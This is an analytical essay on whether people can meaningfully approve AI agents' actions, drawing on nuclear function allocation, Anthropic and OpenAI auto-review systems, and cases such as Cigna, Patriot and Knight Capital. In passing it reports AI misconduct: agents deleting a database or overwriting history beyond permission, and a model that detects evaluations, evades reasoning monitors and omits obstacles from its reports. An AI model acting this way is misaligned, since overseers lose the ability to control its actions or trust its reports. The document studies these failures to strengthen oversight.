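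These logs show that people object to a lot of what agents produce, but they show less about how carefully people look at an action before they allow it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they reviewed agents' code and how they approved agents' actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the other developers it was 67%, too small a difference to mean much. A reviewer can read every line of the finished code and still miss that the agent sent a password somewhere while working on it.

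Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review more carefully. Those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of those who hadn't). Heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. The data are all self-reported, and people may misremember how closely they read a prompt.

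### Cigna's denials

Cigna, a large American health insurer, uses a process called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). Software compares the code for a test with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers that test necessary. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who signs the denial.

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." One doctor denied 121,000 of the claims.

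Cigna replied that the story was full of errors. It said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims it checks, and uses simple code matching without AI. It also said that the check happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

Cigna's doctors could not have read a patient's file in an average of 1.2 seconds, but that doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. If the list of diagnoses was sound and the codes were right, a doctor who read the whole file would often have made the same decision. Appeals don't show the error rate either, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who appealed, the physician Nick van Terheyden, had been denied coverage for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer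 overturned it seven months after the test.

The courts haven't decided whether the process was lawful. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California barred three patients from suing over PxDx because they did not oppose Cigna's evidence that their insurance claims had never gone through it. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the judge let other legal claims about PxDx continue, citing insurance terms that required a "medical director" to decide what was medically necessary. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

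Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In the terms of the 1983 nuclear procedure, this makes a person mandatory, and step 4 is then to check whether a person could do the work. At five minutes a claim, 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, or more than seventy doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna had doctors sign the refusals without manually reviewing each claim. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

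### A tax authority and an army

A reviewer with more time may still lack the information to disagree with the system. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials weren't told why the model had scored a family as high risk. They could examine the application but couldn't tell whether the model had flagged it for a good reason.

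The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority had processed applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, including in the model. A parliamentary inquiry the same year condemned the wider treatment of parents, many of whom had to repay large sums over small mistakes. Officials started many of the fraud investigations themselves, and the law was harsh, so the model and the people checking it were not solely to blame. Neither inquiry measured how often a reviewer corrected a bad score.

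The evidence from Gaza is even more limited. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that they said marked people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing an attack. The officers said that the main check was whether the target was a man, and that the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. That check would miss any man wrongly marked as a militant.

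The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described its systems as tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules. The officers were anonymous and no logs are public, so outsiders can't establish how common the 20-second reviews were, or how many mistakes longer reviews caught.

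### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through without thinking. They may well do so, but the rate alone doesn't show it, because most of the commands were presumably harmless and a careful reviewer would have approved them too.

Suppose two offices each send 1,000 of an agent's actions to a reviewer, and both reviewers approve 97%:

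| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that are wrong | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong actions the reviewer rejects | 18 | 6 |
| Good actions the reviewer rejects | 12 | 24 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong actions that go ahead | 2 | 194 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 3% |

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching errors. Suppose Office A has a good agent and an alert reviewer, while Office B has a poor agent and a reviewer who rejects 3% of everything at random. Both could approve 97% of decisions. Timing the reviewers may not distinguish the offices either, if A's reviewer is quick because she knows the work. A manager could distinguish them by planting 50 errors, of which A's reviewer would reject about 45 and B's one or two.

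Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If the testers rejected about 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code's users do, they were paying some attention at first and hardly any by the end. This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, though the testers had less at stake than someone protecting their own code.

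Baumann and colleagues found the same ambiguity in code. Users kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything, and 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. The higher rate could be due to better code or less strict users. An automatic scan found about three times as many security flaws per line in the code that agents wrote almost alone, which suggests less scrutiny, although the scan didn't examine how users reviewed the code.

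### Replacing the prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by having software do most of the approving. Anthropic released a preview of its version, described in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), on March 24, 2026, and began making it the default on several plans on August 14. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, partly because a programmer can undo the edits. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

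When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act freely, and asks before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second agent that answers these requests in the user's place. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 needed review. The second agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

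OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves 99% of requests, a higher rate than that of the people who were thought to be inattentive. It also refused about 90% of invented cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that it can't be relied on against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### A reasoned reallocation or a retreat?

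The change is well supported for routine commands. Anthropic compared people and software on the same task, roughly as a nuclear panel does in steps 5 to 8, but it used measurements, while the panel relied mostly on judgment. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of the 116 it allowed. Keeping the old prompts as a second check would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have interrupted users throughout the day.

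Anthropic's evidence from real use is less convincing because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Workload clearly drove the decision as well. Trębacz and colleagues complain that agents lower productivity when they stop every few minutes, and Anthropic advertises that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Both companies also had a safety reason to act, because users were switching off the checks altogether to avoid the prompts.

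Neither company has published a test of how well users judge the few requests that still reach them. Anthropic compared its classifier with people worn down by dozens of pointless prompts, and the design was as much to blame for their fatigue as they were. Users who see only a few requests might do much better. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, so they do engage with bigger decisions, though rejecting a plan can be a matter of taste.

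Anthropic's error analysis suggests a better way to divide the work. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly inferred the user's consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Software seems good at spotting dangerous commands, but the user knows what they meant. The function could be split accordingly, as in the nuclear procedure's repartition, by asking the user whenever an action is dangerous and the permission is vague.

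A user who hears from the agent three times in 10,000 actions may also know too little about what it has been doing to answer its questions. The 1983 procedure was meant to prevent this problem by leaving operators some of the real work.

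## When the machine acts faster than a person can review

Suppose an AI agent takes 600 actions an hour and a careful review of each one takes two minutes. Reviewing every action would require 20 people working nonstop. Most companies would instead have software pick out the riskiest actions and send only those to a person. In the snapshot that OpenAI published of its own agents, about 7% of actions needed review. At 600 actions an hour, that would mean 43 reviews, which would take 86 minutes of work every hour.

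### How a queue builds up

One reviewer can finish 30 reviews an hour, which is 5% of the agent's actions. But if exactly 5% need review, she can't keep up, because they arrive irregularly. If nothing arrives for ten minutes, she can't use that time later when six actions arrive together. Over a long enough period, the queue keeps growing.

The simplest queue model assumes that actions arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. The average time from an action's arrival to the reviewer's decision is then

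s / (1 − r)

where s is the average length of a review and r is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With two-minute reviews:

| Share of actions sent to the reviewer | Reviews per hour | Reviewer's time taken up | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 40% | 3 minutes |
| 3% | 18 | 60% | 5 minutes |
| 4% | 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 4.5% | 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
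| 4.9% | 29.4 | 98% | 100 minutes |
| 5% | 30 | 100% | No limit |

At 4%, the average wait for a decision is ten minutes, but about 37% of decisions take longer than that and 5% take longer than half an hour. During an average wait, the agent takes another 100 actions, some of which may depend on the one in the queue.

These figures are rough. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average at 4% would fall to six minutes. Two reviewers sharing one queue could handle 8% of the actions in slightly less than that. The calculation is also based on the assumption that risky actions occur independently, which is wrong when the agent develops a fault, so the wait is longest when the agent is behaving worst. If a fault raises the share from 4% to 10% for one hour, the reviewer receives 60 actions and finishes 30. After that hour she has time for only six extra reviews an hour, so clearing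 the backlog takes about five hours.

The reviewer can shorten the queue by checking each action less carefully. If she spends one minute on each instead of two, the average time to a decision at 4% drops below two minutes. A manager who tracked only the queue would think the process had improved.

In the nuclear timing test, the time required would have to include the wait for a reviewer as well as the review itself. If actions that need approval fail the test, they pile up in a backlog. If a person is only supervising, the agent goes ahead before anyone has looked at its actions.

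### What takes over from the person

Nuclear designers automate reactor protection when people would be too slow to provide it, as British practice generally assumes for the first half hour. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) adds that operators should be able to start a safety system but not cancel one that is acting correctly.

The equipment that takes over is different from the equipment that runs the plant. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024) compares a safety system to the net under a tightrope walker, which responds only when something has gone wrong and could be removed without interfering with the walk. If the protection is part of the control system whose failure causes the fault, ONR gives it no credit unless the company can show that the fault won't disable it. ONR also strongly prefers a safety system to have a single purpose, such as reading a temperature, comparing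 it with a limit and shutting down the reactor if the temperature is too high.

With AI, removing a slow reviewer often leaves only the model the reviewer was supposed to check. If a bank's loan officers can't keep up and the bank lets its AI agent refuse loans alone, it removes the check on the agent's mistakes without making those mistakes less likely.

A company can have a second model review actions instead of a person, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done for their coding agents. In each company's main test, the checking model missed about one bad action in ten. ONR would generally require a robust justification before letting a plant assume that complex technology fails much less often than that. Systems in ONR's most demanding safety class should fail between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 demands. A nuclear inspector might therefore accept a checking model as one modest layer of protection,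 but not as the only protection against a serious accident.

ONR separates dependability, how far people could rely on a system, from dependence, how far they do rely on it, and wants a bigger gap between the two when the reliability is uncertain. Its limit reflects that caution and isn't an estimate of how bad complex systems are. The same reasoning suits AI well, because a model that catches 90% of a company's test cases may catch far fewer cases of an unfamiliar kind. Two models with similar training may also misread the same situation, much as shared software can make several safety systems fail together.

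The difference between nuclear protection and AI is smaller when the harm is easy to measure. A spending cap adds up an agent's payments and blocks further ones once the total reaches a limit. It is about as simple as the temperature trip, and it works however the agent reasons. Nuclear plants also use complicated automation for ordinary control, so an AI agent could reasonably do complicated work under a simple cap.

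But many harms have no such measurement. ONR wants a safety system to measure what matters as directly as possible. It accepts the pressure drop across a plate in a pipe as a measure of flow, for example, but accepts pump speed only with special justification. No instrument can detect whether a tip to the police is false. Counting the forms an agent submits is more like measuring pump speed, because the count gives little information about what the forms contain. For harms like this, the automatic alternative to a person's judgment is usually another model's judgment, and the nuclear precedent gives little support for relying on that.

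### Patriot in 2003

On March 22, 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an automatic identification signal but got no reply, because the Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The soldiers had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

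People therefore made the decision, but in a minute they had little chance to learn anything the computer hadn't told them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. The computer's criteria were also very broad, because engineers had based them on missiles from around the world instead of the weapons Iraq was known to have.

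If the soldiers had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the aircraft had been a missile.

The Army asked its research laboratory how it had got into this position. Hawley (2007), a psychologist at the laboratory, found in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that designers and testers had paid little explicit attention to which functions the automation left to operators, or whether operators could perform them. The 1983 nuclear procedure covers the first question in step 17 and the second in step 4. Tests had also shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the operators' training didn't cover this.

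The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, which was about 0.005% of the sorties but 18% of its 11 engagements. Although the 0.005% makes the system look almost perfect, the 18% is much more relevant to a soldier deciding whether to fire.

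The second aircraft was a US Navy F-18, which Patriot shot down after commanders had tried to add a human check. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they left the system in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it, but kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The interceptor hit the F-18 and killed its pilot.

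The standby rule had made human approval necessary, but the officer didn't realize, or didn't remember, that his order would count as approval. Afterwards the Air Force insisted on authorizing every engagement itself. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight, though luckily no more missiles came.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training. Those additions are essential, because more control alone would not have given the crew that fired on the Tornado more time or better information.

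### Knight Capital in 2012

The staff of Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, had much longer to react. On August 1, 2012, the software that sent the firm's orders to stock exchanges turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An old program on that server could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

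Knight had automated the trading and left people to watch the risk. The main monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the average rate at which those positions grew, the account would have passed its limit in about a second, and even a $100 million limit in under a minute.

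Before trading began, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the faulty program, but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior employees noticed the growing positions. The technology team tried to find the cause while the software was still trading. At one point, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers fail too.

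The International Atomic Energy Agency, in a rule that ONR quotes, requires nuclear designers to assess whether an operator could make an accident worse by misdiagnosing it. Such an assessment might have led Knight to let its staff disconnect the software before they understood the fault. With Knight losing $10 million a minute, they had time to disconnect the software but not to diagnose the fault, and Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect.

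AI agents can leave even less time. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to notice a pattern and stop the agent.

### Keeping people involved at machine speed

A company can have a person **approve a bounded plan in advance**. For example, an agent might propose to close 200 dormant accounts by the end of the day, each holding no more than €10. The approver decides whether to go ahead and which accounts the agent may close. If reviewing such a plan takes 15 minutes, one person could review three plans an hour, covering 600 actions in 45 minutes of work. By the queue formula, each plan would wait an hour on average for a decision, but closing dormant accounts is rarely urgent.

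Someone who approves limits in advance can't respond to later events, such as a customer asking that morning to keep an account. Software outside the agent should enforce the limits, because agents don't reliably follow their instructions. The limits also have to be narrow enough to exclude harmful actions. Patriot's criteria were a kind of limit set in advance, and a friendly jet met them.

**A veto window** delays each action for a fixed time, after which the agent goes ahead unless somebody has objected, even if nobody has looked at the action. If one reviewer received 4% of actions, more than a third of those would go ahead before she had decided under a ten-minute window, and about 5% would under a half-hour window.

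The scheme delays every action it covers, including the harmless ones. That delay is acceptable for most emails and account closures, and even a short one might have saved PocketOS's database. A delay can also help without anyone intervening, because more information may arrive, as it probably would have with the Tornado.

With **a rate limit**, a person decides how fast the agent may work and when to raise the limit. This caps the harm that a repeated error can do before someone stops it:

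maximum loss = actions per hour × loss per action × hours until someone stops it

If a faulty agent pays out €50 refunds 600 times an hour and staff take half an hour to stop it, the bank can lose €15,000. Limiting the agent to 60 refunds an hour would reduce that loss to €1,500. But honest customers would have to wait on a busy day, and the limit wouldn't prevent a single disastrous action.

**An independent automatic stop** shuts the agent down when a measurement passes a limit. People choose the limit beforehand and decide when to restart. ONR expects someone to reset a safety system by hand instead of letting it reset itself when the reading returns to normal. A manual reset lets people decide about restarting when they have time to do so.

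A stop linked to Knight's positions could have ended the episode within a minute. However, false alarms interrupt useful work, and ONR warns that too many can become a safety problem. Operators come under pressure to restart before fixing the fault, and they no longer believe the alarms are real. A stop also protects only against harm it can measure, so it could limit a bank's refunds but not detect an unfair loan refusal.

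The remaining option is to **slow the whole system down** to 30 actions an hour for each reviewer. People then approve every action, but the company loses most of the speed that made the agent attractive. That may matter little for loan refusals, which can usually wait a day. For Patriot, waiting for approval meant being unable to stop many incoming missiles.

Rate limits and automatic stops are the best starting point for agents that handle money or data, because they still work when nobody is watching. They can't replace a person whom the law requires to judge an individual case. If that person can't keep up, the company has to slow the agent down or hire more reviewers.

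### Does the law force a redesign?

Under the 1983 nuclear procedure, if a function requires a person but no person could perform it, designers must change the function. ONR likewise wants companies to analyze operators' tasks early enough to change the design. In July 2026 it published a draft revision of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, which would require companies to minimize the need for people to act quickly and to show that people can complete any necessary actions in the time available.

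The EU AI Act has no explicit rule like this, although its requirement of effective oversight could in principle keep a system off the market. If a hiring system rejected applicants faster than anyone could follow, the provider could still argue that the employer can stop the system and reverse its decisions. The Act doesn't require the provider or the employer to compare the system's pace with the time a reviewer needs.

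EU data protection law comes closer. If a lender's rushed staff confirm whatever the machine recommends, a court may treat the lender's refusals as fully automated. The lender would then have to give its staff enough time to decide, unless an exception applied, but someone would probably have to challenge a decision first.

The US directive on autonomous weapons could also force a redesign, because senior officials are supposed to reject a weapon that doesn't allow appropriate human judgment. But the directive exempts some defenses against very fast attacks from that review. When time is short, nuclear regulators instead ask for strong evidence about the automatic equipment.

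The closest American equivalent to the nuclear rule is the SEC's market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that block orders above limits they have set in advance. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. The SEC found that Knight had broken this rule partly by relying on a monitoring system that couldn't block orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

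The rule applies whether or not the trading software uses AI, and it doesn't assume that someone watching a screen can react in time. A similar rule would be fairly easy to write for agents that spend money or delete files, but much harder for agents that refuse loans or report people to the police, because a regulator would first have to decide what the automatic control should measure.

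## When the tasks cannot be listed in advance

A company can cap an agent's payments because it knows beforehand that the agent can make them. The imaginary bank could allocate every function because it had decided that its agent would do six jobs. But many people use general-purpose agents, which may be asked to summarize a contract, plan a trip or draft a complaint to a supplier. Those functions were not allocated in advance because nobody knew what users would ask for.

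### What nuclear designers know before they start

Before they allocate anything, nuclear designers need a full list of functions and plant states, some experience with similar technology, and estimates of performance that will still be true when the plant is running. All of these are hard to get for a general-purpose agent.

Higgins and colleagues describe how US designers work downward from a plant's goals to its functions and tasks. A power plant keeps the same few goals for decades, so a careful analysis stays useful. An agent gets a new goal from every user. The bank's panel could plan for a customer who was abroad with no other card, but no panel can list the states to plan for in a job no user has requested yet.

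Even when an AI system has one fixed job, engineers can't always define its behavior in advance, as ONR explains in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026). When the requirements are incomplete, "risk assessment lacks a clear reference point", which makes it hard even to identify a failure.

A company could restrict its agent to a list of jobs, as the bank did. That would make the nuclear method usable, but the company would give up much of what people want from a general-purpose agent.

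Companies also have little relevant experience to draw on. The 1983 panel relied on expert judgment informed by similar plants, but a company's experience with agents is usually with a different model from the one it is about to install. Newer allocation methods still require judgment. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), NRC staff reviewed the methods published since 1983 and found that many were qualitative and descriptive. They also doubted that the 1983 approach still suits machines that adapt as they work.

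### How quickly the estimates age

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

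In March, a panel using the 1983 graph would have put this kind of problem in the region where people perform acceptably and machines don't, and assigned it to a person. Eight months later, that decision would have been hard to defend. A company that took half a year to finish its allocation could find its estimates out of date before anyone used them.

The scores also depend heavily on test conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99% for the previous version, so someone who compared that figure with 70.3% might think the newer model was worse.

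Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes OpenAI's disclaimer that its scores "are the maximum at any effort", so a company that runs the model on a cheaper setting shouldn't expect the same results. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't always properly explain how it had run the tests.

### Why a good test result may not hold in use

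Unlike a valve on a test bench, an AI model may behave differently when it is being watched. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports more signs than before that the model detected it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

This makes a clean test result weaker evidence that the model will behave well at work, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves worse when it does not detect a test. A simulator trial can similarly overstate how well a reactor crew will do on an ordinary night shift.

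*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. These omissions may matter more for human approval than an occasional wrong answer. If an agent checking twelve contracts for a penalty clause can't open one of them and reports that it found no penalties, the reviewer has no reason to ask about the unopened contract.

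In the same tests, though, the new models took fewer improper actions on simulated workplace tasks, and extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced the omissions. A company that uses the same model without those instructions may therefore see noticeably different behavior.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A nuclear panel therefore could not use the tests alone to justify an allocation. A company can still learn a lot by testing a model on the company's own work, but it can only test the kinds of work it already knows about.

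### What nuclear regulators let AI do

Nuclear regulators have had to decide how to treat AI in their own field, and their decisions are the most direct evidence on whether their methods carry over to AI. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and its British and American counterparts, ONR and NRC, set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024).

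The regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. Where a failure would do little harm, companies may have more freedom. Where a failure could seriously affect safety but people can check the output before acting on it, as with AI that helps plan maintenance of safety systems, the regulators want a robust checking process. Where people couldn't check the output in a reasonable time, either the AI has to work properly or a sturdier system has to limit the damage. The regulators think a failure in some uses would be so serious that a company would struggle to justify using AI at all.

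The regulators distinguish automation, which follows rules that engineers have written, from autonomy, which lets a system respond to situations that nobody programmed it to handle. An automatic reactor shutdown is automation. The industry's long experience of trusting machines with urgent safety actions is therefore mostly with automation rather than with autonomous systems.

A scale in the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, from 2023, divides AI autonomy into levels:

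| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1: Insight | Gives guidance that wouldn't affect plant safety or control | Make the decisions |
| 2: Collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety or control | Check the recommendations and carry them out |
| 3: Operation | Decides and acts | Supervise |
| 4: Fully autonomous | Decides, acts and adapts | Nothing that the AI relies on |

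Level 2 is stricter than human approval of an AI agent because the person also carries out the action. The NRC expects higher levels to need closer scrutiny, but the scale only describes possible allocations and doesn't specify which functions may reach which level.

CNSC, ONR and the NRC wrote in 2024 that no method existed for calculating how often an AI component would fail, and that testing alone couldn't give significant assurance of safety for most AI systems. The consultancy Adelard, advising ONR in its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), left the frequency of failures out of its risk table because it may be hard to determine.

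The regulators therefore ask for safeguards around the AI, such as conventional software that limits its outputs. They also want people to keep their qualifications, know how the AI can fail, and be able to take control and hand it back. A company should be prepared to move functions from the AI back to people if monitoring shows that safety is declining.

#### The British pilot

ONR and other regulators spent seven months examining two proposed uses of AI with the companies that might adopt them. In one, AI would sort X-ray-type images of welds into cleared and defective. A qualified radiographer would review every image with a defect that needed action, but would review the cleared ones only periodically.

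The companies want the AI to find 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. If it barely met that target, one serious defect in ten would be among the cleared images, where the radiographer looks least. That may be acceptable because the welds have other layers of protection, but the radiographer's review wouldn't be the main defense against missed defects.

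The other use was in handling radioactive waste. One system would estimate from video how runny a sludge was, and qualified staff would decide how much to put in the container. Another would pick out particular items for sorting, and a radiation detector that didn't use AI would check them. The AI detected about 80% of such items. The existing manual process put none in the wrong waste category, and the companies wanted to sort faster without introducing such errors.

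ONR found no fundamental reason these plans would be incompatible with existing rules, though it was not giving formal approval. It chose single-task AI partly because a person can check a defect marked in an image more easily than the many kinds of output a general-purpose system produces. The pilot also found only limited examples of AI in use at nuclear sites, particularly for safety-related work.

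#### The American position

The NRC has called AI "super intelligence" since a September 2026 executive order. It says its existing framework is generally sufficient, but that some areas may need more guidance. An assessment for the agency covered more than 500 regulatory guides and, according to *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), found potential gaps in 71 of them.

One group of gaps involves "implied manual actions", where guides are written as if a person does the work. A rule may therefore appear to require that a person do a task only because its writers never imagined a machine doing it. Dennis also reported that, without guidance, both applicants and reviewers found it hard to tell whether an application was complete.

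At the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* in 2025 and 2026, companies presented AI for searching documents, planning fuel loading, inspecting images and preparing license paperwork. In March 2026, researchers presented a draft report on a paper exercise in evaluating AI for safety. Their example, introduced in September 2025, was software that monitors the condition of equipment.

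Nuclear regulators are applying function allocation to AI, but mostly to AI whose tasks engineers have already defined, so they have largely avoided the problem of tasks that cannot be listed in advance. Adelard expects general-purpose AI tools to become justifiable only in the last phase of its research plan, three to ten years away, and recommends learning to assess systems with limited control before fully autonomous ones.

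### Rules for tasks nobody listed

A company that wants a general-purpose agent now can't wait for that research. It could sort the agent's actions by their consequences and by whether anyone can undo them, as many published schemes do. The same approval rule would then apply to an email to a customer, whatever task the agent was working on.

Somebody still has to recognize a serious consequence when it comes up. OpenAI says that if a user doesn't reply, GPT-6 Astra proceeds on sensible assumptions but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. The model therefore decides which decisions are consequential, although its judgment is what the user wanted to check. Reversible mistakes can also be risky. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet is easy to correct only if someone notices it, and Adelard treats failures that are hard to detect as riskier.

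A more serious problem with sorting actions one at a time is that it can miss the indirect safety effects of actions that seem unimportant. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of AI that looks for turbine maintenance a plant could skip. Although the turbine is separate from the reactor's safety systems, less maintenance could cause more unnecessary turbine shutdowns. The reactor would then shut down too, and its safety systems would have to act more often than they should.

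Suppose the AI proposes 40 cuts, each of which adds a 1% chance of an unnecessary shutdown in a year. A rule that required approval only above 2% would let all of them through. If the effects are independent, the combined chance is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

A person who saw the whole maintenance plan might object, and a limit on the total added risk would stop the cuts. But somebody has to know which total to limit. That is manageable for turbine shutdowns but much harder when an office agent gives a contractor access to one folder after another.

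If a general-purpose agent needed approval for every unlisted task, its users would get many requests, because nearly every task is new to it. Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as they received more approval prompts, so this rule may add less safety than expected.

A company can reduce the number of approval requests by listing the agent's tools and accounts instead of its tasks. It can't predict what an employee will ask for next week, but it can know that the agent has access to a calendar but not the payroll. This works well for narrow tools but badly for a web browser or a program that runs any code, because permission to use either allows the agent to do almost anything, including send a false tip to the police.

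**Widening permissions after a good record** has some support in nuclear guidance. ONR advises companies to start with strict controls when they are unsure of an AI component's reliability, and to relax some of those controls as they learn more. It also wants companies to design systems flexible enough to allow this.

The arithmetic is demanding, though. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent actions, the highest error rate p that is still consistent with this record at 95% confidence comes from

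(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The bank calculated that having a person approve account closures would stop being worthwhile once the agent got fewer than about 0.6% of them wrong. To show an error rate that low from the agent's record alone, the bank would need about 500 closures without a mistake. That would take 25 weeks at 20 closures a week, but OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after about ten weeks.

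A fast agent can build up a long record in days, but the calculation is only valid if the next actions resemble the previous ones and somebody notices the mistakes. Filing 10,000 expense claims correctly shows very little about whether an agent can negotiate a lease. In the waste-sorting plan, a detector would check the items the AI picked out, but nobody has a detector for whether a relative is pressuring a customer to close an account.

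The company will have to repeat the allocation when something important changes. A new tool, different instructions or a new kind of work can matter as much as a new model version. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of software that detects fire in an auxiliary building. Moving it to a room with safety equipment needs fresh consideration even if the software is unchanged.

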